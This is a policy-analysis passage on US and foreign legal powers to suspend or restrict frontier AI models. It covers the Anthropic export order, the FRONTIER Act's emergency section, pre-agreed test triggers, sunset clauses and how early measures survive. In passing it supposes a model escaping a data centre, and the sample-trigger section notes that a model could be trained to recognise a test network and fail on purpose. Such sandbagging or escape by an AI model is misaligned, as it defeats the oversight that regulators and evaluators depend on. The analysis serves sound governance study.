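Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is less familiar but may be more useful. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out those agreements. LawAI suggests that AI developers could use it to agree on a pause or a shared pace of development. That might provide some of the legal protection Amodei asked for in September, but only if the companies and the president all wanted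 an agreement.

The emergency economic powers are poorly suited to an accident at an American laboratory, because a model that escaped from a San Francisco data centre would be hard to describe as a foreign threat. Courts may also resist creative readings of old statutes. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, cites the Supreme Court's decision against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs as a sign that judges distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording.

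### Two orders to Anthropic

The government threatened to use one of these powers in February 2026, for a purpose unrelated to stopping a dangerous model. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and warned that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

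Rozenshtein explains that the government's legal position depended on what it demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, the Act's broad language about allocating services arguably helped its case. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety limits, the retrained model looked more like a new product, and companies can normally refuse orders for things they don't supply. But Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour.

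President Biden had used the same Act to collect safety test results. Under Hegseth, it became a way to pressure a developer into dropping its own limits. A standby authority for safety should therefore let officials restrict a model but never let them force a company to supply or alter one. Officials could still misuse even this narrow power by threatening to suspend a model to win an unrelated dispute.

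The second case was closer to an emergency shutdown. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). It had done so by midnight (R Street, *The Fable Fiasco*).

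The government had found a quick but imprecise way to shut down a model. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security reason. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's criticism that the shutdown order did not rest on "any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the order asking companies to submit models for voluntary testing.

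The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Just Security, the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for semiconductors. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expresses doubt that letting someone use a model counts as releasing controlled technology to them. Rozenshtein, however, found the government's authority plausible.

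Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. The controls had lasted eighteen days, which left courts little time to settle the question. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised, with no due process for the company. He takes no position on whether the order was wise.

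### The parts of a standby authority

The most detailed replacement is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July 2026. Congress has not passed it. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The trigger for the Secretary to act is a "present or impending" risk of a disaster on about the scale that SB 53 covers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Because a risk is only a possibility of harm, it could be "present" long before any harm was close, so a Secretary could read the power broadly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, reads it narrowly. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, but the government could act only on very large dangers. On that reading, the Hugging Face breach would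 have led to a report and probably no order.

The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. Giving the decision to one person makes it faster but also dependent on that person's judgement and motives. Bullock wrote in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, yet Lutnick sent the June letter. Outside auditors could force the Secretary to consider the question, because they would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need such an auditor.

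An order could cover development or internal use as well as release, which matters because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also allows orders limited to certain users, purposes or kinds of access, or lasting only until specified safeguards are in place. In June, officials with this power could have blocked the uses that worried them without restricting most customers.

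A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Renewal is deliberately inconvenient, and if Congress needed two years to pass a permanent limit, the Secretary would have to renew the order about seven times.

The developer could request a fast administrative hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. A 45-day order might still expire before a judge ruled. The bill would be stronger if it let courts decide such cases after the order expired, because a ruling against one Secretary's order could restrain later Secretaries.

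The summary doesn't mention compensation. A developer whose model earns $20 million a day would lose $900 million in revenue during a 45-day suspension and would probably sue. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, so a short suspension might not either. Legislators could require payment only when a court finds that the Secretary had no reasonable basis for the order. This would avoid rewarding careless developers, as paying every suspended developer would, while still giving officials a reason not to overreact.

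Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised order. But an official could use the export rules again by citing a different reason, such as ordinary national security.

### How emergencies persist

Time limits don't always end emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Dozens of other emergencies have outlasted the presidents who declared them.

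The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of vote unconstitutional, and Congress replaced it with a resolution that the president can veto. Congress passed one in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed it and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

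Each renewal of an order under the FRONTIER Act would require new findings that a developer could challenge, which should make orders harder to prolong. But the findings can become routine, especially if a court is reluctant to second-guess officials about a danger it can't assess. The Act could instead require Congress to approve any extension beyond, say, six months, so that an order would end if Congress did nothing.

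### The other proposals

Mowshowitz reviewed a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that already included emergency powers over AI. The 2026 proposals have more political support, and they differ in how close a danger must be before the government can act.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Because this test depends on what a system can do, a powerful model might meet it for as long as it is in use. The SAFE AI Act would set a stricter test, with a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline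 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its sponsors are still consulting on the text, but their published outline would let states adopt stronger protections.

California may act before Congress does. According to the Governor of California, the November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require companies to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. Because several leading developers are based in the state, its orders could have effects far beyond its borders. For example, a governor might have to decide whether to shut down a model that hospitals in other states were using.

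*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The rest of the headline describes these superintelligences as "created in the US", where a British switch could not reach them. That is a good reason not to expect Britain to stop a dangerous model by itself, but a weaker reason to reject a power to restrict British companies' use of such a model or to stop a developer working in Britain. Ministers can make emergency regulations lasting up to 30 days under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but Parliament did not write it with AI in mind. Britain therefore has no dedicated power to act on the findings of its government testing laboratory, which is one of the best.

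In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. Public fear on that scale could tempt a politician to use an emergency power for show.

Supporters can answer the first two points by drafting carefully, as the FRONTIER Act mostly does. They can also reply that without such a law the government acts anyway, as it did with the June order, before anyone has settled these questions. But neither reply establishes when a shutdown is justified. If the law relies on words such as "imminent" and "serious", a frightened official with little time still has to make the hardest judgement.

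### Triggers agreed in advance

An if-then commitment is meant to settle that judgement early. It specifies a capability or event, how to measure it, and how to respond. AI companies adopted the first ones voluntarily. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind planned to test for models "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Competent testers could easily disagree about what counts as limited security.

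*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends such vagueness as necessary for starting early. Companies can try a rough commitment, notice its faults and publish a better one, much as they do with their products. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in the company, thinks critics should ask how often companies improve their commitments. But a company that can revise its commitment can also weaken it when it becomes inconvenient. The company usually chooses how to respond as well, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the "Critical" rating.

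Karnofsky warns that governments can't easily revise rules, because every amendment starts a new political fight. Legislators could avoid some of this by putting the procedure in a statute and letting an agency set the test scores. The FRONTIER Act does part of this. If the Secretary has published methods for measuring a danger, officials must apply them before making a finding. But the bill's emergency section doesn't require this step where no methods exist, so a Secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

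*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) proposes similar commitments for developers in China. Chinese authorities already treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. Their rules require assessments before release and reports after incidents, but Zhang and colleagues find preparation for emergencies underdeveloped.

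### A sample trigger

A legal trigger for cyberattacks might read as follows:

> If a model with its public safeguards on breaks into a hardened test network without human help in at least 3 of 10 attempts, the government laboratory must tell the Secretary and the developer within 24 hours. A second laboratory must check the records within seven days. If it confirms the result, the Secretary must, within 48 hours, limit the model to vetted users for 45 days or publish reasons for not doing so. The limit ends early if the developer repairs the safeguards and the model then fails 20 attempts in a row.

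If testing took four days, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra, this process would take about two weeks from the first test to an order. The laboratory would therefore need access at least two weeks before release. The 30 days in Trump's voluntary scheme would allow this. As in the adaptive pathways described earlier, planners have to work backwards from the date a response must be ready.

A vaguer version might let the Secretary take "appropriate action" against a model that poses "a serious cyber risk". Officials would never have to act under this wording, but could nearly always find a risk if they were in a dispute with a company. The developer couldn't know in advance what to fix.

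A trigger can just as easily be too narrow. Suppose it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that completed the institute's older 32-step attack in all ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview would not have set it off, because it succeeded in only three of ten. A more efficient model could stay below the computing threshold, and a developer could train a model to recognise the test network and fail on purpose.

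The small sample can give the wrong result. A model that truly succeeds 30% of the time has about a 38% chance of winning fewer than three of ten attempts, and so would not set off the trigger. A repaired model that still succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 36% chance of passing the final check. More attempts would reduce both errors. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median computing cost of $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, a very small expense compared with the harm from a wrong decision.

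The institute's Zero Energy results would not have activated this trigger either, because its testers had switched the safeguards off. A second trigger could require stronger protection of the model's weights when tests without safeguards produce such results. Triggers for biological weapons or self-improving AI would be harder to write, because no single test comes as close to the feared event.

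### Contingency plans and exercises

Officials also have to know what to do once a trigger is met. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, studied how earlier crises led to new rules and concluded that governments usually activate something that already exists rather than invent a response on the spot. In 2016, countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, partly because a draft amendment had been ready for years.

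Chatham House recommends preparing AI agreements in the same way. Governments would settle the main obligations beforehand, leave some parts adjustable to suit the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. They could postpone the most divisive questions, such as who pays, until they needed the agreement. That makes a draft easier to write, but the postponed questions may cause delay in a crisis.

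Chatham House wants domestic emergency powers that begin automatically under defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions. Automatic activation would help if ministers were reluctant to confront a powerful company, but a faulty test would then produce a mistaken order. The sample trigger is a compromise that requires the Secretary to act or explain why not.

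Ministers also need technical advice they trust. Chatham House proposes giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and having allied countries form joint rapid-response teams. The institutes already know the companies and test their models. But a formal role could make companies more guarded with them, because the institutes could then help start a shutdown as well as publish results.

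Exercises can expose problems that are hard to see in a written plan, such as two agencies that each expect the other to call the company. They help only if someone fixes those problems. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 and found its plans inadequate. By June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

An AI exercise could begin with a laboratory reporting a dangerous result on a Friday evening. Observers would record how long officials took to confirm the result, find the right legal power and send the company an order it could follow. They would also count how many harmless users lost access. The June order would have scored well on speed but badly on the number of harmless users affected.

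## Can early measures be both reversible and lasting?

Emergency orders should end quickly, but a reporting duty or a testing laboratory has to last long enough for officials to learn from it. If a measure is easy to withdraw, a new government can remove it before officials have learned anything. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until a year later and can't show a trend by itself. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months, so a similar yearly summary would have appeared only once.

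Supporters of early measures want governments to be able to drop a rule when evidence shows that its burdens outweigh its benefits. A president who cancels a predecessor's programme on the first day in office usually has no such evidence. The practical problem is to make a measure easy to end when there is good reason and harder to end otherwise.

### How sunset clauses work

A review clause is milder than a sunset clause. It requires someone to evaluate the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever the result. A law with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it.

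Expiring laws are much older than their modern name. When the first US Congress debated an expiry date for its tax on imports, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one the president or a single chamber could block repeal. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, which Alexander Hamilton defended as a way to force regular public debate.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that expiring laws are especially suitable for newly recognised risks. Legislators' first judgement about such a risk is often wrong, and a scheduled second vote lets them use what they have learned since. If their first judgement is probably right, a permanent law is better because it cannot lapse by accident.

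A sunset clause also changes when people fight over a law. Opponents have little reason to spend money trying to repeal a law that will expire in three years, so officials may have time to build a reporting system without a repeal fight. But supporters must later get the law renewed, which is harder than defending one already in force. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent legislation clearly takes less work for legislators overall.

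His simplest model gives a sense of what companies have at stake. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to a company, and the company values each year's benefit at δ times the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth

v / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10v to the company. A three-year law is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v, so the company should be willing to spend only about a quarter as much to get it. The same arithmetic applies to a company trying to avoid a duty that costs it v a year. But if the law comes up for renewal every three years forever, the smaller stakes in each fight add up to 10v.

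Repeated renewals also make it more likely that gridlock will end a law most legislators support. A reporting law with an 80% chance of renewal each time would have about a 51% chance of surviving three renewals.

Politicians often offer a sunset, or expiry date, to win over doubters, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 American adults to rate proposed laws on drug overdoses or health insurance for the poor, with some randomly assigned a version that had a sunset. The sunset did not increase support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were members of the public considering health policy, so legislators voting on AI may behave differently.

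### The PATRIOT Act's expiring powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After fierce debate, legislators briefly extended the provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. They set a new expiry date for the other two, one covering wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and the other covering access to business records.

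The 2006 law also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of some of its powers. In March 2007 the inspector general reported widespread misuse of national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain customer records without a judge's approval. The audit produced important evidence, but it came a year after the main renewal vote.

Congress renewed the business records power again in 2010 and 2011. Most Americans did not know that the government was using it to collect records of their phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed this in June 2013. In June 2015 the power briefly lapsed before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and extended a narrower version of the power. That version expired in March 2020.

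The expiry date did help by forcing Congress to vote two years after the leak, when it might otherwise have done nothing. But the evidence that changed the law came from the leak, and Congress had approved earlier renewals without it. Legislators could also lack important evidence when voting to renew an AI reporting law. SB 53's most detailed information is confidential, so if California legislators had to vote on renewing the law, most of them might not have seen it.

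### When a sunset produces learning

Lawmakers are most likely to learn from a sunset if someone has to collect evidence before they vote on renewal. In 1976 US states began adopting general sunset laws that required periodic reviews of agencies, and about half eventually did. The reviews required a lot of work from agencies and legislative committees, and states soon lost enthusiasm. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that these laws abolished only "trivial regulations", which legislators would probably have repealed anyway. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical than Gersen and finds that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

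Legislators may also choose an expiry date for reasons unrelated to learning. The 2017 US tax law included 23 sections that lowered individual income taxes and were due to expire in December 2025. According to Underhill and Ayres, the law's expiry dates reduced its projected cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said at the time that legislators expected to renew the cuts and were hiding their true cost. Congress made most of the individual cuts permanent in July 2025.

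An expiry date can also let a separate dispute block the renewal of a useful law, without anyone having to show that the law has failed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share details of cyber threats without antitrust liability, much as AI developers might want to share warnings about their models. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it for a limited period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal was still stuck, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

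A sunset clause for an AI reporting duty would work better with safeguards, including an independent evaluation. Without an evaluation, the expiry date would mostly help lobbyists time their campaigns. The duty could run for five years, with the evaluation due after four. The evaluators would see the confidential reports and publish how many had led officials to act, what the duty had cost companies and which definitions had failed. Legislators would then have a year to vote on the duty separately from other legislation. If they didn't vote, it could continue for one more year, so that an ordinary scheduling failure wouldn't end it.

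AI also makes the date hard to choose. A computing threshold may not stay useful for five years, but three years may be too short to learn much from rare incidents. Legislators could let an agency revise the threshold every year while the reporting duty continued, but SB 53 doesn't allow this.

### How federal measures fared

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Republican platform had promised the revocation, which required only his signature. The Commerce Department had not finished its permanent reporting rules, so they never took effect.

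Finishing the rules might not have saved them. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent agency rules, including those issued late in the previous administration, by simple majority if the president agrees. An agency can't then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. If they had cancelled a completed reporting rule this way, a later president would have found it harder to revive than the unfinished one.

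The US AI Safety Institute has lasted longer. The Biden administration created it in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a much older agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks, foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that he considered burdensome, but it continued testing. When the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Those two agreements dated from 2024 and had survived both the end of the order and the institute's renaming.

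The National Biological Service survived in a similar way. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they ended it as a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. They also abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. For an early AI measure, keeping the staff and their work matters more than keeping the name. A change of remit can still do damage, since a laboratory may stop looking for dangers its new leaders consider unimportant.

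### Britain and the European Union

A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Its later work on the Zero Energy network suggests that it kept its capacity to test dangerous abilities, but researchers worried about discrimination had more reason to regret the change.

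Neither institute had a statute of its own to protect it. Both probably survived because the new leaders wanted the information, and because testing a model for hacking ability appeals to people who dislike regulation. A measure that serves several political goals is more likely to survive an election than one that belongs to a single party's programme.

The European Union put its rules in a statute, so even a delay requires new legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply starting in August 2026. Under the proposal, some could take effect as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products as late as August 2028. One reason was that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Parliament and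 the member states' governments had to approve any change.

The proposal did not postpone the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, which began on schedule in August 2026. Delaying a rule can be sensible when there is evidence that nobody can yet follow it properly. But it also rewards companies that prepared slowly, and they may expect another delay if they are slow again.

### Can Congress protect a regulator from the president?

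Congress used to protect some agencies by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has largely ended this protection for regulators like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is now investigating AI companies. By law, the FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and a president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner without alleging any of these, telling them that keeping them in office was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

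On 29 June 2026 the court ruled for Trump, holding that the limit on removing commissioners was unconstitutional. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, and the court reasoned that officials who exercise such executive power must answer to the president. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

The leaders of an independent federal AI commission with similar powers would therefore have little protection from removal after an election. A president couldn't abolish a commission that Congress created by statute, but could replace its leaders with people who had no interest in using its powers.

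The court did not decide how its reasoning applies to the Federal Reserve, or exactly which offices exercise no executive power. In a separate ruling, it said the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official whom Trump had fired for cause argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A laboratory that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to protection than a regulator, but no court has settled this.

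Congress could avoid the question by putting such a laboratory in the legislative branch. That would protect it from the president but not from Congress. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s, by ending its funding. It never repealed the law that created the office.

### The contest over state laws

State AI laws don't depend on the president's approval, which makes them a useful backup when federal policy changes. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order threatening to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and creating a task force to challenge state laws in court. Neither the threat nor the task force could override a state law by itself. The task force would have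 to persuade a judge that a law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law, but a state that wanted the money might back down without a trial.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy those models. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could still have enforced the new federal standards.

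Preemption would expire after three years unless it was renewed. States could then enforce their old laws again if they hadn't repealed them, but companies used to one national standard would lobby hard for renewal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, which would stop states from responding to new harms. Three years would be a long time for states to wait if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

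The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to Capitol Releases, seven weeks of comments led them to reduce the preemption and sharpen the auditing and reporting rules. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption and said that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. A November revision would preserve stronger state rules, which largely answers Carson's complaint about a ceiling.

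The bill also has two features that would help early measures last. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), officials could adjust its computing threshold by rule, so the law could adapt without a new vote in Congress. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports that developers send to the federal office. If a later administration closed that office, those states would still have the reports.

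Federal preemption can make reporting duties easier to eliminate. When both federal and state laws require reporting, opponents have to repeal several laws to end it. If a federal law preempts the state laws, a later Congress could end all reporting duties in one vote by repealing the federal duties but keeping the preemption. A clause ending preemption automatically if the federal duties lapse would prevent this. SB 53 has a modest version of such a clause in its rule on federal substitutes for incident reports.

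Control of Congress will change in January 2027 because the Democrats won the midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed by then. Its sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it, but they may have to renegotiate how it treats the states. Stan reports that Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar took part in separate Senate talks and disagreed about who should run safety tests. Trump will remain president until January 2029, so a bill he opposes would need two-thirds support in both chambers.

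### What helps a policy survive

Political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied 2,059 US federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that new programmes are more fragile than people often assume. Programmes were more likely to lose funding, change or end when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

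In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, said the same research found that a programme has roughly a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. If that chance stayed constant, only about 60 to 66% of programmes would survive ten years without substantial change. These were mostly programmes that spent money, so a reporting duty might be more or less durable.

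In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when people and businesses reorganise around it and would lose something if it ended. Airline deregulation survived partly because new carriers and routes emerged under it, and because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but it created few groups with a strong interest in keeping them out, and later Congresses added new tax breaks.

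SB 53 has created few such defenders. A company that already writes safety frameworks would lose little if the law ended, and the public rarely sees what the law produces. Illinois's audit requirement may last longer because auditors will earn money from it. But auditors could then defend the requirement even if it stopped being useful, which may make it harder to remove.

The table compares how different kinds of AI measure had fared by December 2026.

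| Kind of measure | Example | What it takes to end it | What survived | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's 2023 order | One signature | Not the order, but the government still tests models | Nobody outside the White House had to agree |
| Agency rule | Commerce's reporting rule | Before completion, only inaction | Nothing in force | Trump took office before officials had finished |
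| Agency | The US and UK testing institutes | A change of remit or a budget cut | Testing staff and company agreements, with altered missions | New leaders also wanted security tests |
| Statute | The EU AI Act | Approval by Parliament and member states | Duties on general-purpose models | Changing it requires broad agreement |
| State law | California's SB 53 | Repeal, a court ruling or federal preemption | The whole law | The president can't repeal it, and Congress dropped its moratorium |

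Five examples can't show that a measure's legal form determined whether it lasted, because the measures also differed in content and popularity. State laws, too, can be delayed or weakened before they take effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. New York weakened its RAISE Act.

A sensible compromise is to put the power to collect information in a statute and leave the details to an agency. Repeal would require a legislative vote, but officials could still correct a flawed reporting form or threshold within months. The statute could also require a public evaluation before the reporting duty is ended and make officials preserve the reports afterwards. A determined legislature could override these requirements, but the next government would at least have a record to consult.

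### Evidence from the next few years

Researchers could list every frontier AI measure that governments weaken or end by 2030 and record whether anyone published an evaluation first. If most had no prior evaluation, reversibility will mainly have helped new governments undo their predecessors' work. The list should also include measures that governments strengthen or leave alone, since some may have survived only because nobody paid attention to them.

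Once California's Department of Technology starts recommending changes to SB 53's definitions, the state will provide an early test of whether officials can revise a lasting law. If legislators adopt sound changes within a year or two, a law can be flexible enough without an expiry date. If they ignore the recommendations for several years, that would strengthen the case for an expiry date or for letting an agency change the definitions itself.

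The American testing centre will face another change of president in January 2029. By then its staff should be able to show which test results led companies to repair a model or officials to change their advice. The new administration could decide to keep the tests based on that record, or it could end them on its first day, as happened with the 2023 order.
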